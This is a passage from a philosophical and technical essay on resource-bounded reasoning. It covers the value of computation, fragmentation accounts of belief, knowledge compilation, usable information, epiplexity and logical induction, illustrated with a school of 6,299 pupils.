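Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already shown that evaluating each step as if it were the last is "untenable in general". They still used this shortcut in a program for Othello, which soundly beat a program that used a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. *Learning to select computations* (2017) instead defines the value of a computation by assuming that the agent will continue in the best way afterwards. On that definition, Watson's first step is worth the full £2.50, because the reasoning it begins is worth finishing.

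Hay and colleagues also prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information is worth £3.50 to Watson and each step costs 25p, so he should plan to take no more than 14 steps on average. In an unlucky case, he might rightly take more. For example, an agent that compares two options by running simulations may find that the results stay almost evenly balanced, so that one more run always seems worthwhile. It can end up spending more on the decision than the decision was worth without having made a mistake.

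### Deciding whether to decide

Calculating that thinking is worth £27.50 takes time, so perhaps Watson should first decide whether to do that calculation. But that decision would take time too, and so would deciding whether to make it. The economist Barton Lipman called a 1991 paper on the problem "How to Decide How to Decide How to ...". The regress is a practical danger for Watson, because the bomb may go off while he calculates whether looking at the note is worth the effort.

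Elga and Rayo grant that an agent must at some point "simply plump for an alternative". They avoid part of the difficulty by having a theorist apply their theory to the agent. The theorist assigns Watson an access table and checks whether his act maximizes expected utility according to the right row. Watson can be rational in reaching for the note without multiplying any probabilities himself, simply because it is the best option by his own credences. This also explains how attending to a sentence can have an expected utility before the sentence is salient, even though Watson couldn't consciously evaluate that option without already attending to the sentence.

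This is a good answer for judging Watson's decision, but it doesn't help an engineer. The engineer has to give an agent a procedure for deciding when to stop thinking, and running that procedure also takes time.

The engineer can do some of this work in advance. De Sabbata and colleagues trained three small language models to decide how much reasoning to write before answering. Each model wrote four pieces of reasoning for every training question. The researchers scored each piece by how much it raised the probability the model gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty that grew with length. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring piece. The resulting models wrote 20 to 37 per cent less than models trained with two more common methods, with similar accuracy.

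Training gives such a model a habit of writing more or less depending on the question, so it doesn't calculate the value of each computation when it answers. Most of the computation involved in deciding how to decide therefore happens before anyone asks a question. This avoids the regress without solving it, since the engineers still had to choose how much training was worthwhile, and the habit may not suit new kinds of question.

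### Bjerring and Tang's objection

Elga and Rayo's theory depends on spreading logical information across many rows. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that even one row, or fragment, contains too much logical information. They accept, for the sake of argument, that minds are fragmented and that ignorance of logic is ignorance about sentences.

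Suppose an agent knows, within a single fragment, that "it rains" and "if it rains, then AC Milan's game will be canceled" both express truths, and that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" both express truths, so does "B". The fragment is a set of possible worlds, so the agent knows in it everything that follows from what it knows there, including that "AC Milan's game will be canceled" expresses a truth.

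That conclusion is harmless, but the same argument works for any number of steps. If a fragment contains some premises and the rules needed to derive a conclusion from them, it already contains the conclusion, even if the derivation is a million lines long. Bjerring and Tang call this *local omniscience*. They point out that two premises and only the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce extremely complex theorems.

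Suppose one row of Watson's table includes the general information that "and", "or" and "not" always behave normally. Whenever he is in that row's condition, he must give Moriarty's sentence a credence of 0 at first sight. But a student who has just correctly recited the rules for all three words could still be tricked into taking the bet.

Elga and Rayo's requirement covers only the sentences salient in each condition, so it doesn't put this general information in any row. They use a coin-toss model to prove that an agent can meet the requirement without being omniscient. The theory is therefore consistent, but it's unclear whether it can describe agents who know a rule in its general form. Bjerring and Tang say that first-year logic students have such knowledge and that it would be ad hoc to deny it.

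Elga and Rayo seem to be right about this. If someone asks a student whether "B" can be false when "A" and "if A, then B" are both true, she will say no and would bet on it. By their own account of choice, the row for that question should make her nearly certain of the general rule.

One reply is that knowing a rule means being disposed to follow it. The student could then apply the rule to one pair of sentences after another without having the general rule in any row of the access table. Bjerring and Tang answer that even if some knowledge of rules is like this, she could also know the general statement. The reply also leaves much of the explanation to whatever process takes the student from one row to the next, rather than to the table itself.

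A defender might appeal to salience instead. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are salient, along with their conjunction S₃. The agent can easily infer "S₂ and S₃", but perhaps it isn't attending to that sentence. Bjerring and Tang find this puzzling, because the agent is already attending to all the parts. The defender has a better case than they allow, since nobody who thinks of two sentences also thinks of every combination of them. But salience only limits what Elga and Rayo *require* a row to include. If the row includes the general rule for "and", then "S₂ and S₃" is true in all the relevant worlds whether or not the agent attends to it.

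The defender could also divide the agent's beliefs so finely that no row has more than a few premises and rules. Bjerring and Tang object that cognitive science has found no sign of such extreme fragmentation. Elga and Rayo have a good answer to this. They don't intend the rows to correspond to parts of the mind. A table describes what information the agent can use in each condition, without specifying the mechanism. A more serious problem is that an agent with very finely divided beliefs might miss even trivial consequences. To prevent this, a modeller has to put enough logical information in each row for the easy inferences, but not so much that the hard ones follow too.

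*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* points out that even Lewis's example has this problem. One of his fragments contained the beliefs that Nassau Street ran east-west and that the railway was parallel to it. In every world that fits both beliefs, the railway doesn't run north-south, so Lewis should have acted in some situation as if the railway didn't run north-south. But he may never have drawn that conclusion or had any tendency to act on it. The paper proposes explaining limited access by how a system processes its representations, without dividing its beliefs.

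### When all the premises are in use

Like Jago, Soysal argues that an agent can have all its premises together and still miss what follows from them. Her character Ola is stuck trying to prove a theorem, and no other task keeps any of her axioms out of reach. The crossword solver can use what he knows about "dreamt" to answer an easier question, but Ola is already using her axioms for the proof. Soysal concludes that treating every such case as fragmentation is ad hoc.

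A May 2004 comment on Schwarz's blog made a similar point about chess. If fragmentation were the only explanation, a player who overlooks the better move while looking at the board would have to have failed to combine their knowledge of the rules with their knowledge of the position.

Elga and Rayo can answer part of this objection, because their theory lets Ola have all the axioms in one row. In that row she lacks information about how "and", "or" and "not" apply to sentences she hasn't considered yet, and she gets it by working on the proof. This describes her situation much better than saying that she has mislaid an axiom. But Ola also knows that *every* sentence derivable from the axioms is true, and a row that contains both the axioms and this general fact already contains every theorem. To avoid that result, Elga and Rayo would have to say that she never has this knowledge and the axioms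 in the same row, which is again hard to believe.

The theory works less well when an act doesn't depend on the meaning of a sentence. Watson's problems are both about sentences, since he has to give the right answer to a puzzle or bet on whether a sentence is true. But suppose the agent in the school has to decide whether to try counting off equal teams. In any row where it is certain that there are 6,299 pupils, it gives the attempt no chance of success, so under the choice rule it shouldn't try, even though an agent that hasn't done the divisions might reasonably do so.

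Bjerring and Tang report a similar objection from the philosopher Hartry Field. A person who thinks she can divide a 60-degree angle into three equal parts will get out a compass. If she thinks a certain map needs more than four colours, she will get out coloured pencils. Neither belief can be true, so both are true in the same possible worlds, namely none. Field doubts that her attitudes to sentences can explain why the two beliefs lead her to act so differently.

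In reply to a related objection, Elga and Rayo say that mathematical beliefs show up mainly in what people say and infer. Frege's table can therefore predict the behaviour of someone with his false belief, although no row gives that belief any chance of being true. This reply works well for Frege, whose mistake was in his writings, but much less well for the agent in the school, which can act on its mistake without saying anything.

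## How the form of stored information decides which consequences are cheap

An access table shows which information an agent can use in each situation, but not how the agent is able to use it. That depends partly on the form in which the agent stores the information and the operations it can perform on that form. In *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* (2025), the philosopher Andrea Onofri examines a simple example from Robert Stalnaker.

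A machine receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together the two results settle whether the sum is odd or even, but the components aren't connected, so nothing the machine does can depend on the sum. Stalnaker then adds component C, which takes the signals from A and B and reports whether they match. (Engineers call this an exclusive-or gate.)

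| Numbers entered | Signals from A and B | Signal from C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,572 and 1,592 | even, even | match | even |
| 1,572 and 1,591 | even, odd | differ | odd |
| 1,571 and 1,592 | odd, even | differ | odd |
| 1,571 and 1,591 | odd, odd | match | even |

C gives the machine no new information about the numbers. Stalnaker says that the information about the sum was only implicit before, because the machine couldn't act on it, and that C makes it accessible.

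The machine's problem was not only that its information was in two places. Stalnaker points out that it also can't use the information about whether the first number is prime, although a single component receives that whole number. The machine would need further components to test for primes.

C also limits what the larger machine can do, since Onofri assumes that C alone controls it. C gives the same signal for two even numbers as for two odd ones, so the machine can't respond to whether the first number is even, although A still registers this. An engineer could build a different machine by adding a switch that sometimes lets A take control.

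### What access requires

Onofri adapts a definition of access from Stalnaker. A system in a given condition has access to information for the purpose of a given behaviour if it is then disposed to make the behaviour depend on the information. The behaviour depends on the information when it would occur if the information were true and would not occur otherwise.

The condition includes how much time and computing power the system has. The purpose matters because a system may be able to use information for one behaviour but not another. Suppose the machine with component C prints "the sum is even" whenever that is true. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes, so for those numbers the machine could also correctly print "the sum is the sum of two odd primes". But it may not be disposed to print that.

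Nonverbal behaviour can also show what an agent knows. In an example that Onofri takes from Agustín Rayo, a farmer knows how much fencing she needs for one side of a square field. At the shop, she loads her cart until it holds four times that amount, then pays. She does the same for square fields of other sizes. Her behaviour depends on how the amount in the cart compares with the amount for one side, which is a good reason to say she knows how the perimeter of a square relates to its side, even if she can't put it into words.

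The definition has trouble with mathematics if, as the philosopher Fred Dretske held, information is what rules out possibilities. If eight employees draw straws and Herman gets the short one, the draw reduces eight possibilities to one. But 1,571 + 1,591 could not have been odd, so a signal that it is even rules nothing out. Onofri replies that the useful information is about the machine's current state. The sum of *the numbers now in the machine* could have been odd, because someone could have entered 1,572 instead. A machine without component C can't make its behaviour depend on whether that sum is odd or even, which is why we wouldn't say it believes that 1,571 + 1,591 is even.

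This reply is a version of Stalnaker's view that people who seem ignorant of mathematics are really ignorant about sentences. Stalnaker notes that the ignorance can also be about representations other than sentences, and Onofri gives maps as an example.

### A machine that checks entailments

Onofri builds a second machine to show how a system can make two easy inferences but miss the longer one that combines them. Component A receives one logical formula and component B receives another. Component C repeatedly applies an inference rule to the first formula until it produces the second or runs out of time. If it succeeds, the machine outputs that the first formula entails the second and halts. Otherwise, it halts without output.

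Suppose the machine has time to apply the rule three times. It needs two applications to get from s₁ to s₂ and another two to get from s₂ to s₃. It will then confirm that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, but when someone enters s₁ and s₃, it will halt without producing a statement. It would do the same if s₁ did not entail s₃, so a user can't tell whether there is no entailment or the machine ran out of time.

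Bjerring and Tang objected that a coherent set of credences can't include both short entailments without the long one. The machine avoids this problem because no set of credences guides what it does. Its grasp of the rule is a disposition to transform formulas, and it has time for only a limited number of transformations.

Onofri concludes that limits on processing need not divide an agent's beliefs. If its beliefs were fragmented, each fragment would guide its behaviour in at least some situations. But when C controls the machine that adds parities, its behaviour never depends on whether the first number is even. That information is in the machine but inaccessible, and no fragment contains it.

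The argument shows that an agent can lack access without having divided beliefs, but Elga and Rayo's tables may still be able to describe such agents. They never meant the rows to be parts of a mind, so they could give each pair of formulas its own row, with the entailment certain in the first two rows and uncertain in the third. However, they would have to run the machine or know how it works to fill in the row for a new pair, so the table would be correct but couldn't predict the machine's answers on its own.

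The two machines also fail for different reasons. Without component C, the parity machine can't respond to the sum for any pair of numbers, however long it has. The entailment machine would find the longer proof if it had a little more time. Onofri compares this with the difference between lacking a competence and failing to perform, and thinks that when people who know some logic miss a consequence, they usually have the competence but fail to perform.

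Onofri does not offer a full account of belief. Such an account would have to specify which information a person must be able to use, for which purposes and in which conditions, to count as believing something. If it required access in every condition, people would have very few beliefs. An account that gave only necessary conditions could rule out some beliefs but could not establish which ones people have. For human beings, a full account would also need evidence about how they process stored information, which an engineer with the plans of a machine already has for that machine. Onofri mentions Solaki and colleagues' model, in which some inference rules use more resources than others, and Christopher Cherniak's 1986 work on short-term and long-term memory as steps in this direction.

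### Reading information off

Both machines start with numbers or formulas in a particular notation, and a different notation could make their work easier or harder. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh describes computation as making implicit information explicit. The numeral "5" and the expression "the cube root of 125" refer to the same number, but a reader can read it directly from the numeral and has to work out a cube root to get it from the expression.

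The school with 6,299 pupils shows how much the notation matters. Here are three ways to store the number of pupils:

| Stored form | Is it odd? | Does 3 divide it? | Is it prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits: 6299 | look at the last digit | add up the digits | 22 divisions |
| Base 3: 22122022 | add up the digits | look at the last digit | 22 divisions |
| Remainders after dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on up to 79: 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, … | look at the first remainder | look at the second remainder | look for a zero |

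In base 3, the quick tests for divisibility by 2 and by 3 are swapped. The list of remainders is the most convenient form for someone planning equal teams, since any number of pupils from 80 to 6,888 is prime if none of its 22 remainders is zero, but someone ordering chairs would have to reconstruct the number first. All three forms determine the same number and so have the same consequences, but which consequences are easy to derive depends on the form.

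Kirsh concluded that whether information is explicit depends more on how quickly a system can use it than on how it looks on the page. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner 2005) lists Kirsh's conditions for explicitness. The symbols must be easy to separate and identify, and they must fit within the system's span of attention. The system must also be able to read them in constant time. What a symbol explicitly encodes then depends on the processes it sets off in constant time. These conditions replace criteria based on printed words, which seem explicit because each has a definite place and meaning, keeps its meaning when it moves, and is immediately clear to anyone who knows the language.

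"Constant time" means that reading takes no longer when the problem gets bigger. A long sentence takes longer to read than a short one, so under this strict condition most written sentences would not be explicit as wholes, even though their words are.

Information can be easy to read but slow to find. Suppose the school keeps one card for each pupil, in the order they joined, and the planner wants to know whether anyone was born on 29 February. Each card shows the pupil's birthday, and the planner can read one card a second. If the only pupil with that birthday is on the last card, finding it takes an hour and three quarters. If the cards were in order of birthday, the planner could open the stack in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the date, and repeat, looking at no more than 13 cards. Sorting by birthday wouldn't help the planner find a pupil by surname, which could still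 take an hour and three quarters.

The birthday in the unsorted stack seems to be explicit by the conditions on symbols, since anyone looking at the card can read it at once. But it is not explicit if explicitness depends on how quickly the planner can use the information. Kirsh's proposal works best if we apply it to the whole store and to a particular question, and count the time to find the symbol as well as the time to read it. Schwarz describes the general problem similarly, as retrieving information in the right format from a database that holds many formats. Retrieval can fail because the conversion is too hard or because the relevant part of the database is poorly indexed.

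Steiner objects to any definition based on how quickly a system can use information, because that speed depends on the system's abilities, and he thinks explicitness should depend on what is physically present. The human visual system, for example, seems to use representations that the rest of the mind can't access, and that would be an odd reason to say they aren't explicit. The definition also doesn't distinguish information that a system could retrieve now from information it is using now. On his own definition, a system explicitly represents something if it contains a distinct structure whose function is to carry just that content.

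His objections are reasonable if the aim is to classify what is in a brain, but they matter less for working out which consequences an agent can reach in time. The birthday on the last card is stored in a distinct structure, and the planner still can't find it before lunch. It is more useful here to follow a suggestion by the philosopher Andy Clark, which Steiner quotes and rejects, and rate information both by how easy it is to use and by how many different uses the system can make of it.

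### What a language can express

The planner could avoid all this searching by keeping only simple tables, but a simple table can't record everything the planner knows. Suppose the table has one row for each pupil and a column for the pupil's team. The planner can write "red" in Ana's row if it knows she is in the red team, but it has no value to enter if it knows only that she is in the red team or the blue team.

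A language with "or" and "not" can record that a pupil is in one of two teams without recording which, but an agent that uses it may have to consider many cases. If the agent knows only this about each of 20 pupils, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or more than a million. Some questions may depend on all of them, for instance if there are also rules about which pupils can't be in the same team.

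In the 1980s, the computer scientists Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman made a trade-off well known: the more a language can express, and especially the more it can leave open, the harder it may be to compute what follows from statements in it. In their example, a computer could quickly check whether one description was more general than another in a small language for describing concepts. Adding one construction to the language made this problem as hard as others for which nobody knew a method that was always fast. In full first-order logic, which has "every" and "some", no algorithm can correctly answer every question about what follows from what.

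Designers can restrict the language or the inferences they expect an agent to make. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, point out that a set of formulas doesn't determine what an agent knows, meaning what it can act on, "without some specification of what sort of reasoning is expected". The same stored sentences could therefore inform one program well but be nearly useless to another that can't make the same inferences.

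### Doing the inferences in advance

An agent can keep the expressive language and still answer quickly if it does the hard inferences in advance. Computer scientists call this *knowledge compilation*. The agent translates its stored sentences once into a form that lets it answer many later questions quickly, though the translation may take a long time.

Suppose the agent in the school has stored two rules for sports day: if it rains, the events move indoors, and if the events move indoors, the caretaker opens the hall. Let a stand for "it rains", b for "the events move indoors" and c for "the caretaker opens the hall". The rules are then

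not a or b

not b or c.

Sentences like these, which join simple statements or their negations with "or", are called *clauses*. Suppose someone asks whether "not a or c" follows, that is, whether the caretaker opens the hall if it rains. Neither rule states this, so the agent has to infer it. If b is true, the second rule gives c, and if b is false, the first rule gives not-a, so "not a or c" is true either way. In general, the agent can take one clause containing b and another containing not-b, and join their remaining parts with "or".

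The agent could instead have worked out all its *prime implicates* in advance. An implicate is a clause that follows from what the agent has stored, and it is prime if no shorter clause made from some of its parts also follows. The two rules have exactly three prime implicates:

not a or b

not b or c

not a or c.

Once the prime implicates are stored, the agent only has to look up the answer. Apart from trivial clauses such as "a or not a", a clause follows from the rules exactly when it contains one of the prime implicates. The clause "not a or c" follows because it is on the list, and "not a or c or d" follows because it contains "not a or c", whatever d stands for. The clause "a or b" does not follow, because it contains none of the three. Establishing this takes as little work as confirming a clause that does follow, whereas an agent with only the two original rules would have to make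 sure that it hadn't overlooked an inference.

Storing all the prime implicates can take much more space than storing the original rules. In the example, the list grows only from two clauses to three. But a chain of 100 such rules, in which each leads to the next, has 5,050 prime implicates, one for every pair of statements in the chain. For other sets of rules, the number grows much faster. Suppose sports day has 10 events, each of which can run if either of two teachers is free, and the day goes ahead if all 10 events can run. This takes 21 rules. A prime implicate about the day going ahead can mention, for each event, the event itself, the first teacher or the second teacher, which gives 3¹⁰ combinations. With the 20 rules about teachers, this makes 59,069 prime implicates. With 20 events, there are 41 rules and about 3.5 billion prime implicates.

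Storing all of these would be foolish. To find out whether the day goes ahead when certain teachers are free, the agent can use the 41 original rules to work out which events can run, then check whether any is missing. *Trading inference effort versus size in CNF Knowledge Compilation* (2013) describes a series of forms between unprocessed clauses and the full list of prime implicates. A number k sets how much inference the agent still does when someone asks a question. At k = 0, the agent stores all the prime implicates and only looks up answers. With a higher k, it can store less and infer more. The original sports-day rules are already enough at k = 1, where the agent only has to follow one forced conclusion after another.

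Prime implicates are one of many target forms. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares many of them by how compact they are and by which operations they allow in polynomial time, meaning that the time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the stored form. These operations include changing the stored information as well as answering questions about it. If the agent learns that it is raining, it adds the clause a, and its three prime implicates become a, b and c. With a longer list, such an update could require a lot of new work, so a form that suits a fixed rule book may be a bad choice for an agent that learns something every minute.

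Some of the forms that Darwiche and Marquis cover are diagrams in which yes-or-no questions, arranged in a fixed order, lead to an answer. The order can greatly affect a diagram's size. Say each of 20 events needs both a teacher and a helper, and the planner wants to know whether at least one event has both. If the order is first teacher, first helper, second teacher and so on, the diagram needs 40 questions. If all the teachers come before any of the helpers, the diagram needs a separate path for every combination of teachers, which takes more than two million questions.

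An agent that can't answer a question in time can therefore prepare for later ones, and whether it should depends on the questions it expects. If preparation takes ten minutes and saves 11 seconds on each question, it saves time overall after 55 questions. But preparation can be worthwhile for fewer questions if the computer does it while idle. The planner in the school needs an answer within five seconds, and the computer may be idle all night, so a table of the 1,229 primes below 10,000 would be worth making even for a single question about the number of pupils. Such a table isn't possible for primes with millions of digits.

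### Information that a limited observer can use

Compilation adds nothing to what follows from the stored sentences, but it clearly leaves the agent better off. Claude Shannon's standard theory of information can't represent this improvement. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a measure that captures it.

An observer wants to predict Y and may look at X first. V is the set of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. Each method f gives a probability to every possible value of Y, and its score is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that turns out to be correct. The score is 0 bits if the method was certain of the right answer and 1 bit if it gave the right answer a probability of one half, so lower scores are better. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average score that any method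 in V can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the observer doesn't see X. The *usable information* in X about Y is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Xu and colleagues also require that the observer be free to ignore X, so seeing X never makes the best average score worse, and usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

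The main example is an encrypted message. Suppose an observer intercepts long messages, half of which order an attack and half a retreat, and tries to predict which order each one contains. Without the message, the best prediction is 50:50, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The observer reads English but can't break the code. The encrypted text looks like noise, so the best prediction is still about 50:50 and the usable information is close to 0. Once someone decrypts the message, the observer can read the order, so the uncertainty falls to 0 and the usable information is 1 bit. Shannon's measure gives 1 bit in both cases, because the encrypted text already determines the order for anyone with unlimited computing power.

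A theorem called the data processing inequality explains why Shannon information can't grow in this way. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Suppose a method f predicts Y well from t(X). An observer with unlimited computing power can also start from X, compute t(X) and then apply f, so it never does worse with X than with t(X). A limited observer may be able to use f but not this combined method, just as someone who reads English can't necessarily decrypt a message and then read it. When the combined method is outside V, computing t(X) for the observer can increase the usable information.

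Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes processing as making existing information easier to use, which doesn't violate the inequality. Both agree that the inequality holds for Shannon information but need not hold for usable information.

The same measure shows what Stalnaker gained by adding component C. Suppose odd and even numbers are equally likely, and the observer can only add up weighted signals and turn the total into a probability. With only the signals from A and B, this observer can't do better than 50:50 on whether the sum is odd, because neither signal makes an odd sum more likely by itself. The usable information about whether the sum is odd is therefore 0 bits without C's signal and 1 bit with it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable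 Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information about something, but little usable information, if the encoding is highly nonlinear. C's signal alone contains no information about whether the first number is even, and no later computation on that signal could recover it.

Usable information also depends on the direction of the prediction. Multiplying 71 by 89 to get 6,319 is easy, but finding 71 and 89 from 6,319 takes longer. Modern cryptography assumes that some functions are practical to compute but not to reverse. Xu and colleagues point out that the input of such a function contains far more usable information about the output than the output does about the input, whereas Shannon's mutual information is the same in both directions.

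### What five divisions are worth

We can now measure the value of partial work, which a simple time threshold counts as zero. Suppose the number of pupils is equally likely to be any whole number near 6,299. About 11.4 per cent of these numbers are prime, so before the agent looks at the number, it has about 0.51 bits of uncertainty about whether the number is prime. How much of this uncertainty it can remove depends on what it has time to do.

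| What the agent can do with the number | Usable information about whether it is prime |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits |
| Look at the last digit | 0.17 bits |
| Divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 | 0.31 bits |
| Divide by all 22 primes up to 79 | 0.51 bits |

Five of the 22 divisions provide about 60 per cent of the information, because small primes rule out so many numbers. If someone has already found the smallest prime factor and written it next to the number, even an agent that can only read gets the full 0.51 bits.

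These figures are averages over many numbers, and partial work that helps on average can mislead in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also defines a measure for single cases, which compares the scores with and without the input. When all five divisions leave a remainder, the agent's probability that the number is prime rises to about 55 per cent. For 6,299, which is prime, this is an improvement of 2.3 bits. But 6,319 also leaves a remainder every time, and it is not prime. Its value is about −1 bit, which means the agent would have made a better prediction by ignoring the divisions.

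Like Skipper and Bjerring's credences, the measure needs a starting point that logic doesn't provide. Someone has to choose V and the set of numbers to average over. The measure also doesn't determine whether 0.31 bits are worth five seconds, because that depends on what the agent can do with a better prediction.

### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Usable information concerns one question at a time. An agent may also want to know how much there is to learn from some data before it knows which questions will come up. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) introduces a measure of this called *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity".

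Suppose we want to describe some data in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a model that captures patterns in the data and the extra bits needed to specify the data given the model. Among the models that run within a fixed limit on computation, we choose the one that makes the whole description shortest. The length of that model is the epiplexity of the data. The length of the rest is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, the part that remains unpredictable to an observer with the same limit on computation.

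A page with the same letter repeated a thousand times has very little entropy or epiplexity, because a tiny model predicts all of it. A long record of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since there is no pattern to put in the model. Well-encrypted messages are like coin tosses to an observer who can't decrypt them, but may have plenty of structure, such as grammar and recurring names, for one who can.

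Finzi and colleagues use the measure to explain facts about machine learning that are puzzling in Shannon's theory. One is that programs can learn from data that other programs computed. A chess program can improve by playing against itself, even though everything the games contain about chess follows from the rules. An observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the games, but a limited learner can find patterns in them that it couldn't have computed from the rules in the time available.

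The order of the data also matters. A learner that sees 71 and 89 can predict their product more easily than one that sees 6,319 can predict its factors, even though in Shannon's theory the total information in two items is the same whichever comes first.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to a computer simulation of financial crises. Even if the simulation is completely deterministic, a risk model given only the simulated prices still has something to learn, because it has to find the patterns within its own limits. If it is also given the simulator's code, the epiplexity that remains in the prices can collapse. The model's uncertainty is about what a fixed procedure produces rather than about chance events, like the agent's uncertainty about 6,299.

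Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, regardless of whether that structure matters for a given task. A program might learn a great deal from the school's records about birthdays, surnames and which pupils join in which month, and still have to do all 22 divisions when the planner asks about equal teams.

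## Logical induction: probabilities for sentences not yet decided

Suppose the planner at the school with 6,299 pupils is thinking of ordering coloured bibs for equal teams. The bibs cost £20 today or £50 on the morning of sports day, so ordering today is worthwhile if the chance that the pupils can form equal teams is above 40 per cent. An agent that can only answer "Yes", "No" or "?" can't help until it has done all 22 divisions, but an agent with a credence can help sooner. Before dividing, it might put the chance of equal teams at 89 per cent, because about 11.4 per cent of the numbers near 6,299 are prime. If the first seven divisions all leave remainders, the chance falls to about 37 per cent, and the planner should wait.

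This agent has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about statements that logic or mathematics already settles. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with ordinary uncertainty, using the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and more thinking won't help. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which we could determine by thinking alone but haven't yet.

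The figure of 11.4 per cent comes from number theory, which provides estimates of how common primes are. Most undecided sentences have no such estimate. An agent that assigns credences to many of them also has to make those credences consistent with one another before it knows how the sentences are related.

### Early proposals

One standard argument for the laws of probability is that a rational agent would never accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But suppose the agent in the school is willing to sell, for 11p, a ticket that pays £1 if 6,299 is prime. Anyone who has done the divisions knows that it is prime, and can buy the ticket for a certain gain of 89p. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that only a logically omniscient agent could avoid all such losses.

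In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker requirements, under which an agent would need at least as much credence in B as in A only once it had proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this does not specify what the credences should be before the proof, when the agent may already suspect that the two sentences are related.

In 1983, Daniel Garber suggested that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Scientists often count a fact they have known for years as evidence for a new theory, once they work out that the theory explains it. A logically omniscient reasoner couldn't do this, because it would have known from the start what every theory implied.

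In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman set out what it takes for probabilities of sentences to be fully coherent, an ideal that a limited agent might approach. He also proposed that an agent's credence in "every number has this property" should approach certainty as it confirms the property for more and more numbers. No program can meet this second demand for every such sentence and also have credences that approach coherence over time.

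### Credences as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of judging credences by bets, but they limit the computing power of whoever is betting against the agent.

Logical induction treats an agent's credences as prices in an imaginary market, which has a share for every sentence in some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 50 per cent in a sentence means a price of 50 cents for its share, and the agent must buy or sell shares at its own prices. The agent can change its prices every day, and Pₙ(A) is its price for sentence A on day n.

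A *deductive process* is a program that adds theorems to a public list each day. In the main example from *Logical Induction*, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The agent has to assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before they reach the list.

A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares, and its orders can depend on all the prices so far. It is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

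To judge how a trader is doing, we need to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. We therefore consider many worlds, each of which makes every sentence true or false, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything on the list of theorems true. As in the models with impossible worlds, we can keep considering a world where 6,299 pupils form equal teams until it conflicts with the list.

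A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its cash and shares, across all days and all the worlds open on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and an agent whose prices meet it is a *logical inductor*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) describes what the criterion rules out as a strategy "with finite risk tolerance that earns unbounded profits".

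Suppose the price of "6,299 is prime" stays at 11 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. A proof reaches the list on day 1,000. By then the trader has spent $110, the most it could have lost. Its shares are now worth $1,000, and it gains another 89 cents every day after that. It exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't leave the price at 11 cents forever. But the criterion allows traders to make *some* money, and this trader was $890 ahead by day 1,000.

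### A trader that doesn't understand the sentence

Suppose that A costs 40 cents and not-A costs 45 cents. Exactly one is true in every open world, so a pair with one share of each will be worth $1. A trader that buys the pair spends 85 cents and is certain to gain 15 cents. If the prices stay the same and it buys one pair a day, it gains $150 in 1,000 days, and there is no limit to what it can gain. If the two prices add up to more than $1, a trader can profit by selling the pair. In a logical inductor, the sum of the two prices must therefore approach $1.

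The sum can still be wrong for a while. If the gap is 15 cents on the first day and halves each day after that, the trader's total profit never exceeds 30 cents, which the criterion allows.

This trader doesn't need to estimate whether A is true, or even interpret what A means. *Logical Induction* presents this as an important difference from earlier methods that combine the predictions of many experts. A trader can improve the prices by correcting one kind of inconsistency, without making any predictions of its own.

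Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the list of theorems includes "A or B", but the axioms settle neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each spends $5. In every open world, at least one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. The main difficulty is that the program has to set prices based on trades that themselves depend on the prices.

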